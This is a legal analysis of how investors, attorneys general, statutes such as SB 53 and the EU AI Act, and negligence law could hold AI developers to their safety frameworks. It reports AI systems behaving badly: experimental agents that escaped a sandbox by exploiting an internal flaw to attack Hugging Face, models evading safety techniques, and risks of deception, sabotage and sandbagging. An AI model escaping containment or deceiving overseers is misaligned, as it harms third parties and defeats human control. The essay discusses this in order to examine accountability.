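Investors have more reason than customers to read a developer's account of its risks, and American law gives them strong rights if the account is false. They can sue without waiting for a regulator, and one class action can represent thousands of them. But securities law compensates them for losses on their shares rather than making the company keep its safety promises. Some developers have also tied their legal form to a safety mission, as a charity or as a company with a stated public purpose, so donors, shareholders and the officials who supervise charities may also have a role in enforcing it.

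### What an investor must prove

The main American rule against securities fraud is Rule 10b-5, which the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal regulator of share markets, adopted in 1942. An investor who sues under it must prove six things:

- the company misstated a material fact, or left out a fact that its other statements needed to avoid being misleading;
- it did so knowingly or recklessly, a state of mind that lawyers call scienter;
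- the misstatement was connected with the purchase or sale of a security;
- the investor relied on it;
- the investor lost money;
- the misstatement caused the loss.

Since *Basic v. Levinson* (1988), courts have presumed that the price of a widely traded share reflects the company's public statements, so anyone who buys at that price relies on them indirectly. A shareholder suing over a false statement in a developer's safety framework could therefore prove reliance without having read the framework, whereas not having read it is a serious weakness in a consumer's case.

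Scienter, or guilty knowledge, is much harder to show. A 1995 statute requires the complaint itself to state facts that strongly suggest it, so the investor has to find those facts before getting access to the company's files. The Supreme Court added in 2007 that guilty knowledge must be at least as plausible as any innocent explanation. A developer that underestimated its model usually has an innocent explanation, because it is difficult to predict what a new model can do.

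Shareholders must also show a loss. Suppose a developer skips a test that its framework requires, releases the model early and beats a competitor. The share price may rise. However dangerous the omission was, the shareholders have no claim unless the truth later comes out and the price falls because of it.

### The stricter rule for share offerings

A company that sells shares to the American public must first file a registration statement describing its business, finances and risks. Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 makes the company liable if the statement, when it took effect, contained a material misstatement or omitted a required material fact. Buyers don't have to prove that anyone meant to deceive them or, usually, that they relied on the statement. The company can reduce the damages by showing that something else caused the price to fall, but it cannot avoid liability by showing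 that it was careful. Directors and underwriters (the banks that sell the shares) are also liable unless they made a reasonable investigation.

The 1995 statute normally protects a company's forecast from investor lawsuits if the company identifies it as a forecast and attaches meaningful warnings, or if the investor cannot prove that the company knew it was false. Congress excluded initial public offerings, in which a company sells shares to the public for the first time, from this protection. Such a company has no history of public forecasts that investors could compare with its results, and it has an obvious motive to exaggerate. But it can still rely on a similar doctrine that judges developed before the statute, under which a sufficiently specific warning can protect an optimistic forecast.

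### Anthropic's registration statement

Anthropic is now subject to both rules. The SEC declared its registration statement effective on November 18, 2026, and Anthropic priced its shares at $83 the same day (Anthropic, 2026). Trading began on November 19, and CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* called the sale the largest initial public offering in history. The sale closed on November 20 at 1.127 billion shares, including the additional shares that the underwriters bought under their option (Anthropic, 2026). At $83 each, that is about $93.5 billion of stock with section 11 rights.

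Ortutay (2026), in *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI*, counted 93 pages of risk factors in the 335-page first version of the document. Anthropic warned that its models could develop too quickly for it to put adequate safety measures in place. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*, quotes the company as telling investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", that its models had become better at getting around some safety techniques, and that its ability to measure their alignment "may decline as a result". These warnings would make it hard for an investor to claim that Anthropic had concealed the general danger of its business.

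A warning can itself mislead, however, if it describes as a possibility something that has already happened. In 2021 a federal appeals court revived a suit against Google's parent, Alphabet, which had kept referring investors to a warning about possible privacy failures after finding a flaw that exposed users' data. The exact wording of Anthropic's warnings therefore matters. On November 2 the company added that it "may imminently meet" its own safety policy's definition of dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI, according to Rijo (2026), *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*. Meeting that definition triggers additional safety rules. In a further amendment on November 10, Anthropic said it had met the definition, based on what it expected from future models. If it had reached that conclusion internally but left "may imminently" in the final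 document, investors would have had a claim much like the one against Alphabet. The warning about inadequate safety measures would likewise be misleading if Anthropic already knew on November 18 that a particular model lacked necessary safeguards.

Statements of opinion follow a separate rule. In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court held that a sincere opinion in a registration statement is not false merely because it proves wrong, but it can mislead if the company leaves out important facts about how it formed the opinion. Buyers may therefore have a claim if a company writes "we believe our safeguards are adequate" when nobody has tested them or the only test went badly. A claim based on more general language would be weak. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) describes the company's legal structure as consistent with its "commitment" to AI safety and responsibility, which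 a judge would probably treat as puffery.

Section 11 covers only the registration statement. Anthropic publishes its Responsible Scaling Policy, which it calls "a voluntary framework", separately, so a false sentence in the policy creates section 11 liability only if the registration statement repeats or incorporates it. Statements elsewhere fall under Rule 10b-5, which places a much heavier burden of proof on investors. In September, for example, Anthropic responded to a researcher's public resignation by pointing to the policy and to its tests for dangerous capabilities, according to City AM's *Anthropic touts ‘strongest safeguards’ as AI warning dogs IPO push*. An investor who thought this response was false would have to prove scienter. The same is true of anything Anthropic has said about safety since the offering.

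New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, whose office helps oversee the city's pension funds, urged Anthropic to pause its initial public offering until it had resolved concerns about safety, governance and the pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. A plaintiff could cite this as evidence that safety information is material to large investors. Anthropic could answer that investors read its warnings and wanted the shares anyway. On November 17, Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) estimated a price of $70 to $78 a share, and a day later the company was able to charge $83. That answer would fail if the company had hidden a specific safety failure, because buyers would not have accepted a risk they weren't told about.

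### Only a loss on the shares counts

Section 11 measures damages from the price the buyer paid or the offering price, here $83, whichever is lower. Anthropic's shares ended their first day at just over $97 (Stan, 2026, *Anthropic shares close 17% above IPO price*). As long as they trade above $83, a buyer who still holds them can recover nothing under section 11, even if the registration statement was false. If a false safety statement caused the price to fall to $60, the maximum would be $23 a share, or about $26 billion if every share qualified. Somebody who bought at $97 and sold at $85 would have lost $12 a share but could recover it only under Rule 10b-5.

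In 2023 the Supreme Court held that section 11 plaintiffs must show that they bought shares issued under the registration statement they are challenging. This becomes difficult once those shares mix with shares from other sources on the market. Plaintiffs must also sue within a year of when they discovered, or should have discovered, the misstatement, and no later than three years after the offering. For buyers of Anthropic's shares, the final deadline is November 2029.

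An investor could also sue because a developer was too careful. Mowshowitz (2026) argued in *Anthropic Files Its S-1* that the registration statement played down both the danger of AI and the company's willingness to bear real costs for safety. Shareholders could sue over either. If a model caused a disaster, they would say that Anthropic had understated the danger. If Anthropic withheld a profitable model to comply with its policy and the shares fell, they could say that it had understated what its caution might cost them. In either case they would be asking for money, and the court would have no reason to order the company to test or secure anything.

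A liability of $26 billion would still give executives and underwriters a strong reason to check what the company says about its safeguards. This enforcement is indirect and works best for precise statements of fact.

### The ExxonMobil cases and exaggerated claims about AI

Precision also mattered in the investor litigation over ExxonMobil's climate statements. The company told the public that it planned its investments using a "proxy cost" of carbon, a price per ton that represented the effect of future climate policies and reached as much as $80 by 2040. Shareholders who sued in Texas in 2016 alleged that the company used lower figures internally. In 2018 a federal judge let most of their case go ahead. The allegation compared one number with another, so it could not be dismissed as a disagreement about how seriously ExxonMobil took climate change.

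New York's attorney general made a similar allegation and took it to trial in 2019. She lost, even though state law did not require her to prove that ExxonMobil intended to deceive investors or that investors relied on its statements. Justice Barry Ostrager found that ExxonMobil's public and internal figures measured different things, and that the state had not shown that any reasonable investor would have been misled. He emphasized that he was deciding a securities case and did not absolve ExxonMobil of responsibility for climate change.

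An AI developer would be in ExxonMobil's position if it published one alert threshold for dangerous capabilities but used a more lenient one to decide on releases. To do better than New York, investors would need to prove that both thresholds applied to the same test and that the difference would have mattered to someone buying the shares.

Courts have started to apply the same distinctions to companies that exaggerate their AI. Upstart, a lending company, had told investors that its AI model responded dynamically to changes in the economy. Shareholders sued after its business deteriorated in 2022, and in 2023 a federal judge in Ohio allowed claims about specific statements like this one to proceed but rejected others as puffery. In early 2025 a judge in New York allowed a claim that the share-offering documents of GigaCloud, an online marketplace, had falsely described its use of AI. In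 a case closer to AI safety, Tesla shareholders alleged that the company and its chief executive, Elon Musk, had overstated how safe and capable its driver-assistance software was. A federal judge in California dismissed their complaint in 2024, finding that some of the statements were plans for the future and that the shareholders had not adequately shown others to be false.

These were preliminary rulings on whether the complaints were legally adequate, so they establish little about what a jury would decide. They do suggest that investors, like consumers, can most easily challenge claims about what a system currently does.

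### Can shareholders challenge the directors' decisions?

Shareholders sometimes sue on a company's behalf, alleging that its directors have managed it badly. These suits, called derivative actions, challenge the conduct itself. In 2023, ClientEarth, an environmental law charity that owned 27 Shell shares, tried to bring one against Shell's directors in the High Court in London. It argued that the board's climate strategy was so inadequate that the directors had breached their duties to promote the company's success and to act with reasonable care.

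English law requires a court's permission to continue a derivative action, and Mr Justice Trower refused it twice, on the papers in May and after a hearing in July. He reasoned that directors have to weigh many competing considerations, and that ClientEarth had not shown that Shell's directors were acting outside the range of reasonable decisions. There was no accepted method for meeting the targets ClientEarth wanted. He also doubted that ClientEarth, which held 27 shares, was suing for the company's benefit rather than to advance its own policy aims. The Court of Appeal declined to hear the case.

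An advocacy group that bought a few shares in an AI developer would face the same objections, and the lack of an accepted method is an even greater problem in AI safety. A narrower claim has better prospects in Delaware, where most large American companies are incorporated. Its courts allow shareholders to sue directors who made no good-faith effort to monitor a risk central to the business. In 2019 the state's Supreme Court allowed such a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice-cream maker whose board had no system for overseeing food safety before a fatal listeria outbreak. In 2021 a lower court allowed one against Boeing's directors over two 737 MAX crashes. The settlement included $237.5 million and changes to how the board oversees safety.

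The Boeing settlement shows that shareholders can sometimes get a company to change how it manages danger. But the plaintiffs in both cases sued after people had died, and the courts asked whether the board was monitoring safety at all, not whether it had chosen the right precautions. A developer whose directors regularly review reports under a safety framework has a good defense, even if they decide to take a large risk.

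### What a public benefit corporation owes

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose charter states a public purpose. Its purpose is to develop and maintain advanced AI responsibly for the long-term benefit of humanity. Anthropic told investors that it must balance this purpose with its stockholders' financial interests and the interests of people its conduct materially affects. This legal form gives its directors more freedom to give up profit for safety than the directors of an ordinary company, who can usually justify caution only as good for shareholders in the long run.

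Delaware's statute gives outsiders almost no power to make directors balance the company's public purpose against stockholders' financial interests. Directors owe no duty to members of the public because of the public's interest in that purpose. Only stockholders can sue over a failure to balance these interests, and they need 2% of the shares or, in a listed company, shares worth at least $2 million if that is less. At the offering price, $2 million buys about 24,100 Anthropic shares. A pension fund or a wealthy activist could easily meet this requirement.

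Winning would be much harder. The statute protects a decision if the directors were informed, had no personal interest in it, and chose something a sensible person could have approved. Suppose Anthropic's directors released a model in violation of the company's safety policy. If they had read the test results, discussed the danger and concluded that the benefits were greater, a shareholder would almost certainly lose. The shareholder could argue that the directors had failed to balance the interests at stake if they had never considered the people the model might harm. The case would therefore depend largely on how the directors deliberated, and the safety policy would be evidence of what they should have considered.

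Dissatisfied shareholders would also struggle to replace the board. A trust with no financial stake in Anthropic generally elects a majority of the directors, and a company owned by the founders holds 50.1% of the votes on most other matters. Anthropic warns in its registration statement that this structure may make it difficult for shareholders to replace directors and managers, according to Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs*. The trust could enforce the safety mission without going to court by choosing directors who take it seriously. Mowshowitz is skeptical and says the trust looks like a body for good governance rather than AI safety.

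### Musk v. OpenAI

OpenAI began in 2015 as a nonprofit that promised to develop AI for the benefit of humanity. Musk co-founded it and donated about $38 million. In 2024 he sued OpenAI, Sam Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, arguing that they had taken his money for a charity and then turned the charity into a business that enriched them and their investors. He later added Microsoft, OpenAI's largest backer, as a defendant.

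Musk's central claim at trial was breach of charitable trust. Such a trust arises when someone gives property for a particular charitable purpose and the recipient accepts it on those terms. The recipient may then use the property only for that purpose. Musk also claimed unjust enrichment, meaning that the defendants had kept gains they had no right to. Normally only an attorney general can sue over a charity's assets, because the public is the beneficiary, but Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers allowed Musk to go to trial as a donor.

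The trial opened in Oakland in April 2026. In May the jury found that Musk had waited too long to sue, and Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and ruled for the defendants. Musk said he would appeal. The verdict did not decide whether OpenAI's early statements about its mission had created a trust, or whether its leaders had breached it.

A victory would not have given Musk much control over safety. He wanted the court to make the defendants give up their gains, remove Altman and Brockman from their posts, and undo OpenAI's conversion, all of which concerned who owned and ran the organization. A donor who wanted to enforce a safety promise would do better to put it in a written grant agreement, for example by requiring the charity to spend the money on testing models before release. A court could then enforce that condition, but it could not use the grant to regulate the rest of the charity's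 work.

### The conditions on OpenAI's restructuring

Attorneys general have more power than donors because they supervise charities on the public's behalf. OpenAI's nonprofit parent was a Delaware corporation with its headquarters and assets in California, so OpenAI needed to satisfy both states' attorneys general when it decided to turn its business into a public benefit corporation. Either could have gone to court to block the plan. In October 2025, California's Rob Bonta signed a memorandum of understanding with OpenAI, and Delaware's Kathy Jennings stated that she did not object, subject to conditions.

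Several of the terms concern safety. The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, keeps the power to appoint and remove the company's directors. On safety and security, those directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' financial interests. This is stricter than the ordinary duty of a public benefit corporation, which would let them balance the two. The foundation's Safety and Security Committee, which is separate from the internal advisory group in OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, oversees how the company develops and deploys models. It can require safeguards and can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds would permit it.

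These terms have two features that the White House commitments lacked. OpenAI accepted the conditions in exchange for the attorneys general letting the restructuring proceed, and it made each promise to an identified official with the authority to investigate charities and take them to court. If the company released a model after the committee had ordered it to stop, Bonta or Jennings could ask a judge to enforce the order without having to show that a consumer had been deceived or that a share price had fallen.

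The terms are harder to enforce if the committee does nothing. The committee can halt a release, but the terms don't state a level of risk at which it must do so, so an attorney general could not easily prove a breach just by showing that it had allowed a dangerous model. The committee's clearest power also applies to releases, whereas the agents that attacked Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on experimental models that OpenAI was still testing. For that incident, a regulator could probably make more use of the duty to put the mission first on safety questions, although it would need the directors' internal records to prove what they had considered.

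Members of the public cannot enforce the terms themselves. The attorneys general could demand the terms only because OpenAI had started as a charity and wanted to restructure. They have no such leverage over Anthropic, which has always been a for-profit company.

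## What changes when a law requires developers to follow their frameworks?

Since January 1, 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to follow their own safety frameworks. The state's attorney general can sue any large developer that doesn't, whatever its legal form, even if the failure didn't deceive or harm anyone. But developers still write their own frameworks, so the law's effect depends largely on what they choose to put in them.

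### The text of SB 53

The statute, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), covers "frontier developers", meaning those that have trained, or started training, a general-purpose model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including any later fine-tuning. Only "large" frontier developers need a framework, meaning those that, together with their affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. A young company could therefore train one of the world's most capable models and not need a framework until the year after its revenue passed $500 million.

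SB 53 requires a large developer to "write, implement, comply with, and clearly and conspicuously publish" its framework. The framework must cover ten subjects, but the developer decides how to approach each one. The subjects include its thresholds for dangerous capabilities, its safeguards, its use of outside assessors and its protection of model weights. The framework must also address risks from using models inside the company, such as the danger that a model will get around the people overseeing it.

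The statute requires the framework to address only catastrophic risk. It defines this narrowly, as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evading its developer's or user's control. A promise about privacy or teenagers' mental health falls outside the statute even if the company includes it in the same document.

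Large developers must review their frameworks at least once a year. After a material change, a developer has 30 days to publish the new version with a justification. The statute sets no standard for the justification, so a company could weaken a safeguard and explain, truthfully, that its competitors had never had one. It is also unclear which version applies before the new one is published. A developer might change its rules on Monday, release a model on Tuesday and publish the change three weeks later. A court could hold it to the old version, the only one the public had seen, but the developer would reply that the statute allows the delay.

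SB 53 also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage it. Large developers are also banned from making such statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The ban requires no link to a purchase, which removes the main difficulty with treating a framework as consumer advertising. However, it exempts good-faith statements that were reasonable in the circumstances. The UCL's fraudulent branch has no such exemption, so the older law is stricter on this point.

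Under SB 53, a large developer that breaks its framework, makes a banned statement, or fails to publish or report what the law requires faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only the attorney general can sue for the penalty. The statute does not define a violation, so the total would be much larger if a judge counted each day a model stayed on sale rather than each model. The penalty section does not provide for an injunction. It also applies only to large developers, so a smaller developer that lies about catastrophic risk violates SB 53 but faces no penalty under it.

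### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

Within six weeks of the law taking effect, a watchdog group called the Midas Project accused OpenAI of breaking it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model that Sam Altman described as the company's first to reach the High level for cybersecurity under its Preparedness Framework. According to *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026), the framework requires special safeguards for models with high cybersecurity risk, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding their true abilities. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without these safeguards.

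The Midas Project says the High cybersecurity rating was enough to trigger this clause. OpenAI says a model needs the extra safeguards only if it combines that rating with long-range autonomy, the ability to operate independently for long periods. It said GPT-5.3-Codex had not shown such autonomy in testing and that its internal experts, including the Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed this. OpenAI conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous" and said it had tried to clarify it in the safety report that accompanied the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the documents did not look ambiguous.

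SB 53 contains no rule for resolving ambiguities in a framework. Courts tend to read an unclear contract against the party that drafted it, and similar reasoning would favor the Midas Project, because OpenAI could have written a clearer sentence. But courts are also reluctant to penalize anyone for breaking an unclear rule. The clarification in OpenAI's safety report is of limited help to the company, because if it materially changed the framework, OpenAI had to publish a modified framework and a justification within 30 days.

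Even on its own reading of its framework, OpenAI had to be right about the model's autonomy. It acknowledged having no definitive test for autonomy and relied on proxies. The Midas Project argued that the proxies could not settle the question because an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

The exemption for good faith covers what a developer says about its compliance, but not the duty to comply. If a judge preferred the Midas Project's reading, OpenAI could owe a penalty for the release even if it had reasonably believed, and said, that it was following the framework.

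A representative of the California attorney general's office told Fortune that the office was committed to enforcing the state's AI laws but could not confirm or deny any investigation. The Midas Project could not seek a penalty itself, because only the attorney general can do so under SB 53.

### SB 53 and the Hugging Face attack

In November, California Attorney General Bonta sued OpenAI over the attack on Hugging Face. The complaint's caption lists the UCL and the Civil Code section on public nuisance, but not SB 53. The opening pages do not cite SB 53 either, although they allege that OpenAI broke its own internal policies, which closely resembles what the statute forbids. The complaint may still include a claim based on SB 53, because the state can bring one through the UCL's unlawful branch.

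SB 53 requires developers to report a "critical safety incident" to California's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. But KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* concluded that OpenAI did not have to report the attack, because the law covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and because it excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running.

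Under California's law, one type of reportable incident requires no injury: a model uses deceptive techniques to subvert its developer's controls or monitoring in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk. The law excludes this behavior only in evaluations designed to elicit it. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, not whether they would deceive OpenAI, so California could argue that the exclusion does not apply. It would still have to show that the models used deception. By OpenAI's account, they exploited an unknown flaw in an internal service that fetches software, then moved from machine to machine until they found one with internet access. A judge might consider that a break-in rather than a deception.

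The duty to comply with a framework is more promising, since frameworks must cover internal use. But the state would have to show that OpenAI broke a specific commitment about internal testing, and that the commitment appears in a document SB 53 governs. OpenAI and Anthropic have each written a separate document for the statute. When Anthropic published its document in December 2025, it still called its Responsible Scaling Policy voluntary. A company with two documents can argue that only the one it wrote for the statute binds it.

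The state could reasonably respond that SB 53 defines a framework by its contents, as "documented technical and organizational protocols" for catastrophic risk, so a policy that meets this description may count whatever its title. Even if a court accepted the developer's argument, the ban on misleading statements about managing catastrophic risk would still apply to the voluntary policy.

### Can private plaintiffs borrow SB 53?

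Private plaintiffs can also use the UCL's unlawful branch. Lawyers call this "borrowing", because the plaintiff takes the rule from one statute and the right to sue from the UCL. Plaintiffs already bring UCL claims against developers. In April 2026, an anonymous plaintiff suing OpenAI and Altman in *Jane Doe v. OpenAI Foundation* (2026) brought one alongside five claims for negligence and defective products. If borrowing works for SB 53, a private plaintiff could ask a judge to order a developer to follow its framework without waiting for the attorney general to act.

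California's Supreme Court has let plaintiffs base UCL suits on statutes they could not sue under directly. In 1998 it allowed a private group to sue a supermarket chain under the UCL for selling cigarettes to minors, although the criminal statute the group relied on gave private parties no right to sue. In *Rose v. Bank of America* (2013) it allowed customers to base a UCL suit on a federal banking law even though Congress had repealed that law's private right to sue. Under the court's general rule, another statute blocks a UCL suit only if it actually bars the suit or clearly permits the conduct.

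SB 53 does neither expressly. The attorney general's exclusive power concerns "a civil penalty", which private plaintiffs cannot obtain under the UCL, where they can seek only an injunction and restitution. SB 53 also provides that its duties are cumulative and "do not limit any rights or remedies under existing law", and the UCL is existing law. California's legislature has expressly barred borrowing before. Its 2018 consumer privacy statute states that nobody may use it as the basis for a private suit under another law, and SB 53 has no such sentence. Without borrowing, SB 53's duties on smaller developers would have no obvious sanction.

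A developer would answer that the legislature chose a single enforcer for a technical and politically delicate law, and that allowing thousands of potential plaintiffs would defeat the purpose. It could cite SB 53's whistleblower provisions, which let employees sue over retaliation, as evidence that legislators considered private suits and allowed them only there. Precedent supports this argument too. In 1988 the state's Supreme Court held that private parties could not sue insurers under a provision on unfair claims handling, and California courts have since rejected UCL suits that rest on that provision alone. Judges may also decline to hear a UCL case that would require them to do a regulator's work, and they could see deciding whether a model's safeguards satisfy a framework as that kind of work.

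The plaintiffs have the better argument on the text, because the legislature limited who could collect penalties but did not restrict other remedies. They are more likely to have difficulty with a requirement that voters added to the UCL in 2004, that a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the unlawful practice. A company that had to pay for repairs after an escaped agent broke into its systems could meet this requirement, but a person who merely feared such an attack could not. Even a successful plaintiff could enforce only the commitments in the framework.

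### New York's RAISE Act

Newsom described SB 53 as a blueprint for other states when he signed it, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. New York followed it closely with the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027. Large developers will have to publish and follow a framework, and report safety incidents within 72 hours instead of California's 15 days. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee them, and the attorney general can sue for penalties.

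The bill that New York's legislature passed in June 2025 would have prohibited developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it that December only after agreeing with legislators on amendments that removed this prohibition and brought the text close to SB 53. As a result, a court will mostly ask whether a release was consistent with the developer's own framework, whereas under the original bill it could have asked how dangerous the release was.

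Borrowing is also harder in New York, because its consumer law has no equivalent of the UCL's unlawful branch. Private plaintiffs can sue over deceptive practices, but a breach of the RAISE Act is not automatically a deceptive practice. A customer would need to show that the developer's statements about its framework were misleading, and would face the same difficulties as in other consumer law claims.

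### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act imposes duties that do not depend on what a developer has promised. Providers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk" must evaluate the models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and maintain adequate cybersecurity. The Act presumes a model is in this category if its training used more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

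A Code of Practice published in July 2025 sets out how a provider can comply. Companies that sign its safety and security chapter agree to adopt a framework, set criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable, and hold back a model that does not meet them. They also send the framework to the European Commission, the EU's executive, and report to it on each model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the whole Code, xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

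Signing the Code is voluntary, and the Commission cannot fine a company just for departing from it. But a signatory can use the Code to demonstrate that it complies with the Act, and it loses that advantage if it doesn't follow the Code. A company that hasn't signed, like Meta, has to demonstrate compliance another way. The Code therefore has more legal force than the Seoul commitments, although both are voluntary.

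The Commission has been able to enforce these duties since August 2, 2026. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself, and require the provider to reduce a serious systemic risk. It can also restrict a model's availability, have the provider withdraw or recall it, and impose fines based on worldwide turnover. Providers of models that were on the European market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

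Under a less prominent provision, a developer in talks with the Commission about a systemic risk may offer commitments to reduce it, and the Commission may make them binding by formal decision. This turns a voluntary promise directly into a legal obligation, and neither California's nor New York's AI statute has a similar provision. The developer must still make the offer, but a company facing a possible recall has good reason to do so.

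Private enforcement is less certain in Europe than in California. The EU AI Act gives the Commission exclusive power to supervise and enforce the rules on general-purpose models, but another provision adds the Act to the list of laws over which consumer associations can bring collective actions. A national court would have to reconcile the two provisions before hearing an association's claim that a developer had broken these rules, and it might well leave the matter to the Commission.

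### Loose frameworks

Suppose one developer promises not to release a model that could help make biological weapons until outside testers have spent a month trying to break its filters. A second promises only to consider the testers' advice. Both release similar models after a week of testing, having considered and rejected advice to wait. Under SB 53, only the first has broken the law, although both models pose the same danger to the public. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, made a similar point when he called OpenAI's alleged violation especially embarrassing given "how low the floor SB 53 sets is".

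SB 53 does require frameworks to cover certain subjects. If one omitted thresholds or internal use, the attorney general could seek a penalty for failure to publish a compliant framework. He might also argue that a string of vague intentions does not amount to "protocols". But SB 53 gives him no basis for objecting that a clear threshold is too high or a clear safeguard too weak. It also does not stop a developer from lowering its standards. KQED reports that the Future of Life Institute's latest index found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned promises to pause development near certain red lines. SB 53 would have required them to publish and justify such changes, but not to reverse them.

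Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, defends it as a meaningful law that Governor Newsom was willing to sign. Newsom had vetoed Wiener's previous bill, SB 1047, which would have required developers to take reasonable care against catastrophic harm. Wiener had good reason to accept less, since under a weaker law the state still gets reports and a published standard. But to pass their laws, California and New York have now both given up a general rule against unreasonable danger and instead required developers to follow their own policies.

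Lax frameworks are a smaller problem in Europe, because a developer that follows one can still violate the duty to mitigate systemic risk. But the Code leaves each company to propose its own criteria for acceptable risk, and if the Commission disagrees with them, it must be able to explain why they are inadequate. That requires staff who understand the models nearly as well as the developers do.

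### Federal preemption

Federal law could preempt the state statutes, and SB 53 provides that it does not apply where preempted. In December 2025, President Trump signed an executive order directing the Justice Department to create a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and the Commerce Department to identify laws it considered too burdensome. He also threatened in the order to withhold some broadband funding from states that kept such laws. But a president cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force has to persuade a judge that a law conflicts with the Constitution or existing federal law. Congress has not passed a general AI statute that SB 53 could conflict with.

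Only Congress could settle the matter quickly, but it has repeatedly failed to. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That November, supporters tried to put preemption into the annual defense bill. According to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025), a bipartisan group of 36 attorneys general objected. Congress left the provision out.

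Later proposals have combined preemption with federal safety rules. In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, circulated a draft that would preempt state laws for three years, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). The preemption would cover laws related to AI development, according to GovTech's *Proposed Federal AI Bill Would Pre-empt States for 3 Years* (2026), and SB 53 is one of those laws. In July, Obernolte and Scott Franklin, also a Republican, introduced the FRONTIER Act, with Trahan among the cosponsors. It would set national standards for risk-management frameworks, incident reporting and independent audits to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Mandatory audits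 would improve on SB 53, which only requires developers to describe how they use outside assessors.

Senate negotiators went further in September. Their draft would create a duty of care for AI companies and let the federal government block unsafe models, but would also override state AI laws, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). None of this has become law. Eleven AI bills cleared committee over the summer, but none had reached the House floor by mid-September (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*). In mid-November, a comprehensive bill was still waiting in Congress despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). Democrats will control both chambers from January, and Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects that this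 could bring a federal standard but will not end the patchwork of state laws.

Which claims plaintiffs could still bring would depend heavily on the wording of any preemption clause. A clause aimed at state laws on AI development would displace SB 53 and probably UCL claims based on it. Ordinary deception claims would have a better chance of surviving. In *Cipollone v. Liggett Group* (1992), the US Supreme Court held that a federal statute on cigarette warnings preempted some claims that a manufacturer had failed to warn smokers, but not claims that it had lied to them, because the duty not to deceive applies to everyone and isn't specific to smoking. California could make the same argument for its deception claim against OpenAI. Its nuisance claim would be more likely to be preempted, since an order to remove the nuisance would amount to a state rule about how to develop AI. A federal duty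 of care could make up for these losses if Congress let plaintiffs sue over a breach, but not if only a federal agency could enforce it.

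## After harm, can a developer's own framework prove negligence?

Negligence law already applies to AI developers and will continue to unless a legislature displaces it. A person injured through an AI system can therefore sue the developer for damages and use the developer's safety framework as evidence.

### What an injured person must prove

A negligence claim requires duty, breach, causation and damage. In a hypothetical case, a developer promises in its framework that outside experts will spend a month attacking a new model's cybersecurity filters before release. A competitor launches first, so the developer cancels the testing. A criminal gang gets past the filters, uses the model to write ransomware, and locks a hospital's computers to extort payment. The hospital shuts down, and a patient dies on the way to another one. Her family sues the developer.

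The family must first show that the developer owed the patient a duty of care. This is usually easy, because American courts now tend to recognize a general duty not to create unreasonable risks to others (Choi 2024, *Negligence Liability for AI Developers*). The exceptions mostly concern harm that somebody else inflicts, as the gang did here.

Breach means that the developer fell short of the standard of care. The standard is objective, so a developer cannot excuse itself by pleading ignorance of a commonly used technique. But according to Choi, it would not have to adopt research not yet well established in practice.

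Causation requires that the patient would have lived if the developer had taken care, and that her death was not too remote or unforeseeable a result of its carelessness. Negligence also requires actual damage. If the gang had never attacked, nobody could have sued for negligence over the cancelled testing, however reckless it was to cancel it.

The same rules cover research inside a company. *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance* (van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung, 2024) describes a hypothetical developer whose researchers prompt a model to create a computer worm, which escapes the test environment and damages machines around the world. It says the company could plausibly be liable under existing law. A business harmed by the much smaller attack on Hugging Face could make the same argument.

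### Industry custom and the company's own rules

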